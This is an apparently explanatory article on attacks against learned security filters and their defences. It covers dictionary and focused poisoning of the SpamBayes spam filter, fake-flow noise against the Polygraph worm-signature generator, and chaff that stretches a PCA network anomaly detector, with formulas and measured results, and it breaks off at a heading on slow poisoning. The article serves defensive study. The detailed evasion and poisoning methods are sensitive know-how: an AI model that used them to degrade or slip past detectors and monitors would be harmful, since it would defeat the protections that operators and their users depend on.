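# Protecting machine-learning security filters from junk data and floods

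## How security filters learn, and where junk and floods get in

A security filter admits or stops items that reach a computer system. Spam filters do this for email, intrusion detectors for network traffic, malware classifiers for program files and bot detectors for visits to websites. Early filters used rules that people wrote, such as a list of forbidden phrases. In a learned filter, a program fits the rules to data, usually a large set of past items labeled "harmful" or "legitimate". Anomaly detectors are learned filters that often use no labels. They fit a model of normal activity and flag whatever departs from it.

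Machine learning suits security filtering because attackers keep changing what they send. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning by Biggio and Roli, describes how this happened with spam. Spammers misspelled the words that marked their messages as spam and added innocuous ones. In 2005 they began to put the sales pitch inside an attached image, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added random noise to their images. A filter that regularly refits its rules to recent mail can follow such changes with much less manual work, but anyone who can send mail may also be supplying training data.

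Junk input is data that someone has made noisy, irrelevant or malformed so that a filter learns or decides wrongly. A flood does harm through its volume, even if every item in it is harmless.

### Features, a score and a threshold

A learned filter works on features, which are measurable properties of an item. For an email they might be the words it contains and how often each occurs; for a network connection, its duration and the number of bytes sent. Training is a search for the rule that best links features to labels. In the standard formulation, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, set out for security filters, the training program picks the rule *f* that minimises

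Σ loss(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λ·ρ(*f*)

The sum runs over all training examples *x* and their labels *y*, and the loss is a penalty for each wrong answer. The term ρ(*f*) measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how much that counts. Penalising complexity discourages rules that merely memorise the examples. Every example adds a term to the sum, including any that an attacker wrote.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, works. SpamBayes uses its training mail to compute a spam score for every word, roughly the probability that a message containing that word is spam. For a new message, it treats the words as independent and combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining many weak statistical tests into one. It labels the message as spam if the combined score is above an upper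 threshold, legitimate if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between. Many other filters have a single threshold.

The filter will make some errors wherever the operator sets the threshold. A false positive is a legitimate item judged harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item judged legitimate. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Lowering the threshold for blocking raises recall, but it usually also blocks more legitimate items.

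Operators periodically retrain the filter on some or all of the old and new data. This relies on stationarity, the assumption that the items the filter will judge come from the same distribution as the items it trained on. Ordinary change already weakens this assumption, and Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over either the training data or the items to be judged can easily break it.

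### One email's path through the filter

Suppose a message advertising cheap watches arrives at a company. The mail server accepts it, and the filter extracts its features, computes a score and compares the score with the threshold to decide whether the message goes to the inbox or the spam folder. If the message resembles an attack on the company, the system may also alert the security staff. The recipient might report the message as spam or move it out of the spam folder. Either action labels the message, and the system stores the message with its label to train the next version of the filter.

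The live input is the easiest part of this path to reach, since anyone who knows an address can send messages to it. An attacker can word a message so that it scores low, or send a million messages at once. The filter also loads files that the operator's own systems produce, and a malformed file can do similar damage without an attacker.

Attacking through the training feed takes longer, because the attacker must wait for the filter to retrain. Placing data in the training set to change what a filter learns is called poisoning. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. A message correctly labeled "spam" can still do damage if it contains many ordinary words, because the spam scores of those words then rise. Researchers attacked SpamBayes in this way. Where users supply the labels by pressing a button, an attacker with enough accounts can also supply false labels.

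Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case bound, proved by Kearns and Li in 1993, on how much malicious training data a filter can tolerate. If the filter may err on at most a fraction ε of items, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can, in general, prevent it from reaching that target. For a target of 1% error, this is just under 1% of the examples. Real attackers rarely have such complete control, and real filters are not always the worst case, so the bound does not predict how much data an attacker would need to control in practice.

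The path ends at the queue of alerts. Analysts have limited time to decide which alerts to investigate, a task called alert triage. The US non-profit MITRE describes an attack that exploits this limit in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an attacker can send data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. The attacker doesn't need to influence what the filter learns or get any harmful items past it.

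### Three questions about any attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learned filters by the attacker's influence, the kind of security violation and how specific the target is.

**Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works only through live inputs. The watch seller's attack is causative. The seller first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and waits for the filter to retrain on it as legitimate mail. The seller then sends the real advertisement, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Both texts use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that checks only which words are present cannot tell them apart. The trick fails if the campaign starts before the retraining. An exploratory attacker would instead disguise the advertisement itself. Biggio and Roli note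 that most researchers now call the two types poisoning and evasion, though "evasion" is an awkward name for a flood, which may not need to evade anything.

**Security violation.** An integrity attack causes false negatives that let harmful items through, which is what a virus author wants. An availability attack stops the filter from serving its legitimate users, usually by causing false positives. For example, an unscrupulous merchant might want a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

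**Specificity.** Barreno and colleagues treat this axis as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few items, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a broad class. An attacker might train a spam filter to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid, or to block normal email in general.

The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Floods of live input are exploratory availability attacks. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, and the bounces, out-of-office replies and complaints bury the victim's real mail. In another, an attacker delays legitimate messages by sending many emails with images to a filter that analyzes images much more slowly than text. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues found such attacks on the learning part of a system uncommon, and suspected that attackers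 had easier ways to deny service.

The meaning of "availability" has widened since then. A year later, Huang and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, described availability attacks as causing so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. They added privacy violations, in which an attacker extracts confidential information from the filter.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in its current taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. There an availability attack is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Two of its subtypes matter for junk and floods:

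- **Availability poisoning** corrupts training so as to cause "indiscriminate degradation of the ML model on all samples". The damage is usually large enough to show up in standard measures such as recall, but an operator who finds it that way may already have put the bad filter to work.
- An **energy-latency attack** goes after computing cost. The attacker sends inputs that cancel the benefit of optimisations in the hardware or the model, so that each answer takes more time and far more energy. It requires only the ability to submit queries.

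An energy-latency attack relies on specially made inputs, but a large volume of otherwise normal requests can also exhaust a system. MITRE calls this *Excessive Queries*. The requests overwhelm capacity, delay legitimate users and raise the operator's costs.

### Why a small rise in false positives matters so much

A hypothetical intrusion detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. It has 90% recall, so it catches 90 attacks and misses 10. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also raises false alerts on 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate events. The security staff therefore receive 10,089 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

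Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × recall ÷ [P(attack) × recall + P(legitimate) × false-positive rate]

With the numbers above, this is 0.00009 ÷ (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. Legitimate events outnumber attacks 9,999 to 1, so false positives make up nearly all of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise the result only to 1%. The table shows the effect of changing the false-positive rate while recall stays at 90%, assuming an analyst needs one minute per alert.

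| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 2% | 19,998 | 0.4% | 335 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one person can read all the alerts in a morning, and nearly half of them are worth investigating. At 1%, reading them would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The rate has risen by less than one percentage point, and the detector still passes 99 of every 100 legitimate events, but hardly any organisation could use it. An attacker may therefore be able to disable a detector just by raising its false-positive rate by this much.

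Axelsson made this argument as early as 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson's traffic figures were assumptions. There were no experiments on how intrusion analysts cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

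Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. In the example, a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time, while the one that catches 90 attacks would be right 99.0% of the time. The same is true of research data. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used 3.5 million network flows, and a program that labeled every one "benign" would be right 97.47% of the time.

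False positives make up a smaller share of flagged items where harmful items are common, as spam is in many mailboxes. But a spam filter usually acts without a human check, and each false positive may be a message that somebody needed.

### Three defences and what they cost

Barreno and colleagues expect every defence to involve a trade-off, because changes that make a learning algorithm better at withstanding the worst attacks will generally make it less effective on average. This loss of effectiveness takes a different form in each of the defences below.

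**Input validation** means checking that data has the expected form, size and origin before a filter uses it, and rejecting or repairing whatever fails. For example, a mail system might refuse attachments above a certain size or repair a broken header. These checks usually take little computation, but they reject some legitimate items that break the rules, such as mail from an old program that writes its headers badly. They also miss correctly formed junk, such as a valid email stuffed with dictionary words. If the rejected data is something the filter needs, such as an update, the system can let everything through (fail open), block everything (fail closed) or keep using the last version that worked (fail stale). The operator should choose one of these in advance.

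**Sanitisation** removes suspicious examples from the training data before the filter trains on it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that poisoned examples typically differ from the ordinary ones that no attacker controls. However, unusual legitimate examples also differ, so sanitisation loses some legitimate data. If a company has just opened an office abroad, its first emails in a new language may look like outliers, and a filter that never trains on them is more likely to block the next ones. Sanitisation often takes extra computing time as well, and it can miss poison that is scarce or well disguised. Vassilev and colleagues report this weakness for backdoors, which are learned responses that appear only when an input carries a marker chosen by the attacker.

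**Rate limits** cap how much one source may send in a given time. A source cap limits the share of the training data that one user, account or address may supply. Both work without identifying junk, so they help against floods of items that look harmless individually. But they can also restrict legitimate sources that are unusually busy, and people who share an address, and therefore an allowance, with many others. A source cap also discards honest data from the largest contributors. Both defences depend on telling sources apart, and an attacker who opens many accounts gets a separate allowance for each one.

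## A spam filter trained on whole dictionaries

Training data always contains some mistakes, so designers of learned filters test how much bad data their systems can tolerate. Polygraph, introduced in 2005, generates signatures for computer worms. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the traffic in its pool of suspected worms was not from worms. A year later, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that 50% to 67% bad data could often defeat Polygraph if the attacker chose what that data contained. In 2008, a team at Berkeley disabled a popular spam filter by controlling only 1% of its training messages.

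### Noise that a worm sends along with itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a signature is a pattern of bytes that a firewall uses to recognise it. Polygraph targeted polymorphic worms, which re-encrypt their code so that no two copies look alike. The copies still share some bytes, because the attack that breaks into the victim's software works only with those bytes. Perdisci and colleagues simulated a web-server worm whose only distinctive part was two bytes long.

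Polygraph looks for the common bytes by comparing two pools of network flows, a flow being the data sent over one connection. One pool holds innocuous flows. The other holds suspicious flows, which a separate component collects, for example by recording everything that reaches a honeypot (a decoy computer with no legitimate visitors). From these pools Polygraph builds three kinds of signature. A conjunction signature is a list of byte strings that must all be present, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in a certain order. A Bayes signature gives each string a score,

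score = log [P(string | suspicious flow) ÷ P(string | innocuous flow)]

and matches a flow if the scores of the strings in it add up to more than a threshold. It uses only strings that occur in at least 20% of the suspicious flows.

Random noise does little harm to this design. Unrelated flows share few distinctive strings with the worm or with each other, so the step that groups similar flows tends to leave them out. Even if 80% of the pool is noise, the worm's fixed bytes still occur in the other 20%, which is just enough for the Bayes signature.

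The worm that Perdisci and colleagues designed sends every victim a fake flow along with the real one. A honeypot stores both because they come from the same source at about the same time. The fake doesn't have to infect anything, so it can contain any bytes. To make it, the worm copies itself, shuffles the bytes, removes the ones that all worms share, and then puts back a few random strings from that copy. A worm and its own fake therefore have longer distinctive strings in common than two worms do. Polygraph groups flows greedily. At each step it merges the pair whose joint signature would cause the fewest false positives, and it never undoes a merge. It therefore tends to pair each worm with its fake, and the resulting signature omits the bytes that would identify the next copy.

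To defeat the Bayes signature, the attacker also puts pieces of a string that is fairly common in normal traffic in the fakes. One such string is "Firefox/0.10.1", which occurred in 12% of the web requests sampled. It contains six overlapping nine-character pieces, and each gets a moderate score. A normal request from that browser contains all six, so it can outscore the worm. In one test with ten worms and ten fakes, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also matched 11.74% of harmless flows. Any higher threshold missed every worm.

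The attack succeeds only if it defeats all three signatures at once. With one fake per worm, or 50% noise, it nearly always ruined the Bayes signature, but it defeated all three in only 44.4% of 45 trials using one pair of common strings and 20% of 20 trials using another. With two fakes per worm, those figures rose to 62.2% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues had to write their own version of Polygraph from its published description because the software was not public. Still, the 80% tolerance clearly held only for noise unrelated to the worm.

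Polygraph's designers published their own attacks the same year. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, pointed out that an operator can keep fake flows out of the pool by checking whether each flow really breaks into the software, though such checks slow a server down a lot. They then showed that a worm can mislead the learner even if every label is correct. Suppose each copy of the worm includes each of α useless extra strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about α·*p*^*s* of these strings have appeared in every copy so far, and they end up in the conjunction signature. A new copy escapes if it lacks any of them, which happens with probability

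1 − *p*^(α·*p*^*s*)

With 400 extra strings, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, the signature misses 70% of copies. Hamsa, a newer signature generator, missed 5% under the same conditions, because it stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false positives.

Newsome and colleagues thought spam filters had the same weakness. For example, a spammer could fill messages with words typical of a job offer. The recipient would correctly mark them as spam, and the filter might then block a real offer.

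### How SpamBayes scores a message

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this kind of attack on SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use much the same learning method as SpamBayes.

SpamBayes first counts how many spam and legitimate training messages contain each word. (It also counts other items, such as parts of web addresses.) The raw spam score of a word *w* is

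P(*w*) = spam share ÷ (spam share + legitimate share)

where "spam share" is the fraction of spam messages that contain *w*, and "legitimate share" is the same for legitimate messages. A word that is equally common in both gets 0.5. How often the word occurs within a message makes no difference.

A word that has turned up once, in a single spam, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value *x*:

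*f*(*w*) = [*s*·*x* + *N*(*w*)·P(*w*)] ÷ [*s* + *N*(*w*)]

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets the strength of the pull. With the defaults, *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the word seen once in spam gets a score of 0.75. The smoothing hardly changes the score of a word seen in hundreds of messages.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method:

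*H* = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln *f*(*w*))

*S* = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln (1 − *f*(*w*)))

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) ÷ 2

χ² stands for the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of words used. If most of the words have high spam scores, *H* is close to 1 and *S* is close to 0, so the message score *I* is close to 1. For a typical legitimate message it is close to 0. By default, the lower threshold is 0.15 and the upper one is 0.9, with "unsure" in between.

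Nelson and colleagues consider it nearly as bad for a legitimate message to be labeled "unsure" as "spam". If unsure messages go to a separate folder, the user has to keep searching it for real mail. If they stay in the inbox, the user also has to read the spam that was labeled unsure.

### What 101 emails do to a word

The attacker in this study can write the body of an email but has little control over its headers. The victim retrains the filter, perhaps weekly, on all the mail that has arrived, and always trains on the attack emails as spam, which is their correct label.

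Under these rules, the best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail is the dictionary attack, which includes every word that might appear in that mail. This works best because adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and a higher word score almost never lowers a message's score.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "meeting" occurs in 500 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam, while "escrow" occurs in 20 and 2. Both words have a raw score of 0.09. Then 101 attack emails arrive, each containing the whole dictionary, and the filter retrains on them as spam.

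| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before → after | Raw score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 → 151 | 0.09 → 0.23 |
| "escrow" | 20 | 2 → 103 | 0.09 → 0.83 |

The attack adds 101 spam messages to the count of every word, and a rare word appears in too few legitimate messages to outweigh them. "Meeting" still counts as evidence of legitimate mail, but "escrow" is now strong evidence of spam. The smoothed score of a name that occurs in one legitimate email and no spam rises even further, from 0.25 to 0.99. This hurts the user because names and technical terms often identify a message as real business.

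The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words are rare. If a legitimate message has ten scored words, five as common as "meeting" and five as rare as "escrow", its score rises from less than 0.001 to 0.62, which means "unsure". If eight of the ten are rare, the score rises to 0.95 and the message goes to the spam folder.

Nelson and colleagues drew their test mailboxes from a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, that spam researchers had built from the mail of the energy company Enron. One attack used the 98,568 words of Aspell, an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 emails from the Usenet attack to 10,000 training messages caused the filter to misclassify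 36% of legitimate mail. A simulated attack that contained every possible word soon caused the filter to classify all legitimate mail as spam.

Spam was still easy to catch and even scored higher than before. But few people would keep a filter that hides a third of their real mail, and a user who switches it off will see the spammer's advertisements.

An attack that makes up 1% of the messages makes up a much larger share of the words, because each attack email is very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all of the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from any one email. In the test collection, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages had more than 5,000 words or other counted items, so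 a limit at that level would have affected few of them, although the collection lacked many of the original attachments.

A limit like this forces the attacker to send more emails, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can divide the dictionary among them. With 5,000 words per email, one pass through Aspell takes 20 emails, and 101 passes take 2,020. Those emails would make up 17% of the training mail instead of 1%, and a flood of that size is much easier to notice or to stop with a source cap.

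Mason, who created SpamAssassin, also wrote that a 2004 report had described a very similar attack and that spammers did not seem to have used it in the four years since. The Berkeley researchers later collected a few real emails, dated 2006 to 2010, that contained strings of unusual words and no sales pitch. They could not tell whether the senders were trying to poison filters, and the volume was too small to affect a large provider. Google, however, has since reported organised attempts to skew what Gmail's filter learns.

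### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows something about a particular future email can target it with far fewer words. For example, in a focused attack, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Once the filter has trained on this spam, the bid resembles spam, while other mail is hardly affected. Words missing from the attack emails become slightly less suspicious because they now occur in a smaller share of all spam.

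Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate emails, using a clean mailbox of 5,000 messages. In the main test, the attacker sent 300 emails and had a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly. When that probability was 30%, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the training mail, which does not fit a mailbox of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and a probability of 50%, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. Twenty targets is a small sample, but the attack clearly doesn't require the exact text of the message. Bids often follow a template, which makes their words easier to guess.

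The attack emails can also be of ordinary length, so a limit on words per message would not affect them.

### Rejecting messages that do damage

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that they called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Filters that look for outliers ask how unusual a training example is. RONI instead measures what happens to the filter's decisions when it learns from the example. To test a candidate email, the defender does the following:

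1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 as a quiz set. Half of each set is spam.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the quiz set and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. Repeat this with five independent draws, and average the results.
5. If the candidate does too much damage on average, leave it out of the training data.

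The small training sets are important here because one email has a large effect among 20 messages, but its effect would be hard to see in a mailbox of 10,000.

The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 emails from each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Every attack email caused the filter to lose, on average, at least 6.8 of about 25 legitimate quiz messages. The most harmful ordinary spam message caused it to lose 4.4. Any cutoff between these numbers would catch every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

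That gap is narrow for a test of only 120 messages, and the test did not include legitimate mail as candidates. Four of the same researchers published a larger test in 2010, with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages and small filters trained on 100 messages each. This time they set the cutoff by measuring the impact of 50 ordinary messages, and rejected any candidate whose impact was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The table shows how the full filter performed afterwards, with 1% of the training mail poisoned in each attack.

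| Training mail | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail called spam | Legitimate mail "unsure" | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Aspell attack, no RONI | 66% | 12% | 23% | 98% |
| Usenet attack, no RONI | 47% | 24% | 29% | 99% |
| Attack with every word, no RONI | 4.6% | 83% | 12% | 100% |
| RONI, with or without these attacks | 95% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 87% |

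When there is no attack, RONI lowers the acceptance rate for legitimate mail by two percentage points, and the filter labels most of the affected mail "unsure". Recall rises from 80% to 87%, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that some ordinary emails harm the filter more than they help it.

RONI's computing time is a more serious problem. With the 2008 settings, checking 10,000 messages means training about 50,000 extra small filters and testing each on 50 messages. In the 2010 test, training took about a hundred times as long as usual, although the researchers had not optimised their program or run it in parallel. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, just when the filter needs to learn from them, but nobody measured how often that would happen.

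RONI does badly against the focused attack. It can only detect damage to messages in the quiz set, which doesn't include the rival's bid because the bid hasn't arrived yet. In 2008 RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. In 2010 it removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even then, the filter still marked 79% of the targets as "spam" or "unsure".

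### Moving the thresholds instead

The other defence in the 2008 paper leaves the attack emails in the training data and adjusts the filter's two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all messages, including spam. If legitimate mail still scores lower than spam, raising the thresholds could restore the filter.

The defender trains a filter on half of the training mail and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, let *A* be the number of spam messages that score below *t*, and *B* the number of legitimate messages that score above it. Both are errors if *t* is the only threshold. The defender computes

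*g*(*t*) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

which rises from 0 to 1 as *t* increases. The lower threshold goes where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. In a second version the values are 0.10 and 0.90.

This defense protected legitimate mail quite well. At every attack strength the researchers tried, the filter sent none of it to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount "unsure". However, it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up just 1% of the mailbox. The user would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, which is the work the filter was supposed to save.

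The formula helps explain this. At the upper threshold, *g* = 0.95 means 19 spam messages score below the threshold for every legitimate message above it. Both counts can be tiny before an attack, but afterwards many legitimate messages have high scores. If 100 of them are still above the threshold, 1,900 spam messages must be below it, out of 2,500 in the half that the defender scored. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned to try other settings.

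### Impact-based filtering since 2008

RONI needs clean mail to measure against. Nelson and colleagues drew their small training sets from the filter's existing mail, which they assumed was clean. If 1% of that mail is already poisoned, a random set of 20 messages has an 18% chance of containing an attack email. Adding another attack email then changes the filter little, so the candidate looks harmless. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes RONI as a defence that depends on a trusted set of examples, which people may have to select by hand. Such a set can be expensive or impossible to collect, and a defender who could collect a large one might as well train the filter on it alone.

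The trusted examples also have to resemble what honest users send. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested RONI in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes. The task was to recognise handwritten digits. The quiz set had 10,000 images with all digits equally represented, but the honest participants had very uneven data. RONI gave a negative score, meaning rejection, to every participant in every round except one honest participant who held images of the digit 1.

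RONI also did poorly on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), it sometimes did worse than no defence, and in one comparison it raised the model's error by 18.11%. The attacks in that paper were more sophisticated than a dictionary attack, since the attacker computed the poisoned points to do as much damage as possible.

Other researchers tried to repair the blind spot for focused attacks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version, tRONI, which measures how each training example affects the verdict on one particular target. tRONI works through a list of cutoffs, rejecting the most harmful examples first. An attacker who knows about the defence can make each poisoned example do less damage. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out a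 more basic problem, which is that the defender has to know which item the attacker wants misclassified. The customer in the bidding example might guess that bids are at risk, but most users could not list every message they must not miss.

Much of the later work is about how much computation these methods need. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls RONI sample-inefficient and says its designers did not specify how to choose the subsets on which to measure impact, even though the choice affects how much poison the method finds. SpamBayes can retrain quickly because its training is mostly counting. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining a large neural network once for every example is usually infeasible. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its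 behaviour would change if a given example counted slightly more or less.

These estimates can be wrong in ways that help an attacker. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that the estimates tend to understate the effect of removing examples, especially when the model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. This happens even with simple models such as logistic regression. They constructed poisoned data that a detector based on ordinary influence functions would miss, and proposed a corrected estimate that would catch it with little extra computation.

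By 2026, some defences used influence only as a first pass. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) addresses poisoned training data for models that summarise text. It estimates each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and flags the top 20% as suspects, then a second filter examines their content. RONI relied much more heavily on impact, deleting emails on that basis alone. The second check makes the newer method more forgiving of legitimate but unusual examples. Poison that ranks below the top 20% still gets through, and the method still needs clean documents.

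The choice of what to measure also made a large difference. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared several ways of ranking training examples to find poison. TracIn, a method that adds up how much each example shifted a chosen behaviour during training, found about 50% of the poison when the researchers measured the model's loss on its whole response. When they measured the loss on its explanation, TracIn found 11%, barely more than the 10.5% found by picking examples at random. Another method, GradSim, found 22% at best, and after the researchers removed the examples it flagged and retrained the model, the attack still worked about 80% of the time. Like the user of tRONI, the defender has to guess correctly what the attacker is trying to change.

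## A network traffic detector trained on padded traffic

The dictionary attack caused a spam filter to block legitimate mail. Some of the same Berkeley researchers also tried to make an anomaly detector for network traffic miss a later attack. They added meaningless traffic, which they called chaff, while the detector was training. This integrity attack requires no false labels, since the detector learns from whatever crosses the network.

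### How the detector models normal traffic

The researchers studied Abilene, a US research backbone that carried traffic between cities. Local networks connected to it at 12 sites. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, or at the same one, so Abilene had 144 flows. An operator wants to know when a flow surges, for example because of a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms its victim with traffic. But the operator cannot observe flows directly, only the total traffic on each link. On Abilene that gave 54 measurements every five minutes, or 2,016 sets a week.

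In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed detecting surges from these totals with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data that have many dimensions. It works here because most links get busy and quiet together. The detector does the following:

1. Subtract each link's average for the week, and treat each set of 54 numbers as a point in a 54-dimensional space.
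2. Find the direction in which the points are most spread out, as measured by their variance. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and continue until there are four components. On Abilene, four captured most of the variance.
4. For each new measurement *x*, compute the part that the four components cannot reproduce:

residual = (*x* − *m*) − *V*·*V*ᵀ(*x* − *m*)

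Here *m* is the set of averages and *V* is a matrix whose columns are the four components. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. Because normal traffic drifts, the researchers assumed the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic.

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, and the detector uses one component. At busy times both links carry 10 units more than average, and at quiet times both carry 10 units less. The component is the line on which A and B change by equal amounts. During an attack, A carries 30 units more than its average while B stays at its average. The nearest point on the line is 15 units above average on both links. This leaves a residual of +15 on A and −15 on B, which has a length of about 21. If the alarm threshold is 15, the detector catches the attack.

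*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) found that PCA detectors are hard to tune in practice, even when nobody is attacking them. On Abilene, the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles aligned closely with the normal components. An attack along either flow therefore left little residual, and an attacker who happened to choose one would not need chaff.

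### How chaff stretches the model

In the two-link example, suppose the attacker adds 40 units to link A at busy times during the training week, and nothing at quiet times. A now swings 30 units to either side of its new average, while B still swings by 10. The component tilts towards A and now follows the line on which A changes three times as much as B. If an attack again puts A 30 units above its average, the nearest point on the line is 27 units up on A and 9 up on B. The residual is +3 on A and −9 on B, and its length of about 9.5 is too short to raise an alarm. The chaff has also raised A's average by 20 units, so the attacker can send even more traffic before A is 30 units above it.

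Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on real Abilene traffic. Their attacker controls one site and adds chaff to the flow that will carry the attack the following week. The simplest method is to add a fixed amount in a random half of the five-minute periods. A better one is to watch the traffic entering at that site and add chaff only when it is above average:

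chaff = (current traffic − average traffic)^θ

where θ sets the strength. This makes the peaks higher and leaves the quiet periods alone, so it adds a lot of variance for the amount of traffic sent.

Without chaff, the detector missed about 4% of attacks. With the second method, adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Nelson's more detailed dissertation on the same case, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reports 28% for the 10% increase. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with a 10% increase and to more than 90% with a 30% increase. Nobody could know that much, and the operator would probably notice 30% more traffic. The calculation showed that chaff works best in the flow that will carry the attack, so the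 attacker doesn't need to interfere with the large flows that dominate the model.

The operator can't repair the damage by moving the threshold. When chaff reached 20% of normal traffic, the detector performed close to chance at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more components did not help.

The researchers got these numbers by simulating an attack on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 periods of a test week. They used the two consecutive weeks in which PCA missed the fewest attacks, and they made every attack the same size. Measuring false positives was harder because nobody knew which surges in the real traffic were legitimate. Nelson counted a period as legitimate only if the flow was close to a smoothed version of its own history. This rule excludes legitimate but unusual periods, which are the most likely to cause false alarms, so the real false-positive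 rates may be higher.

### Slow poisoning

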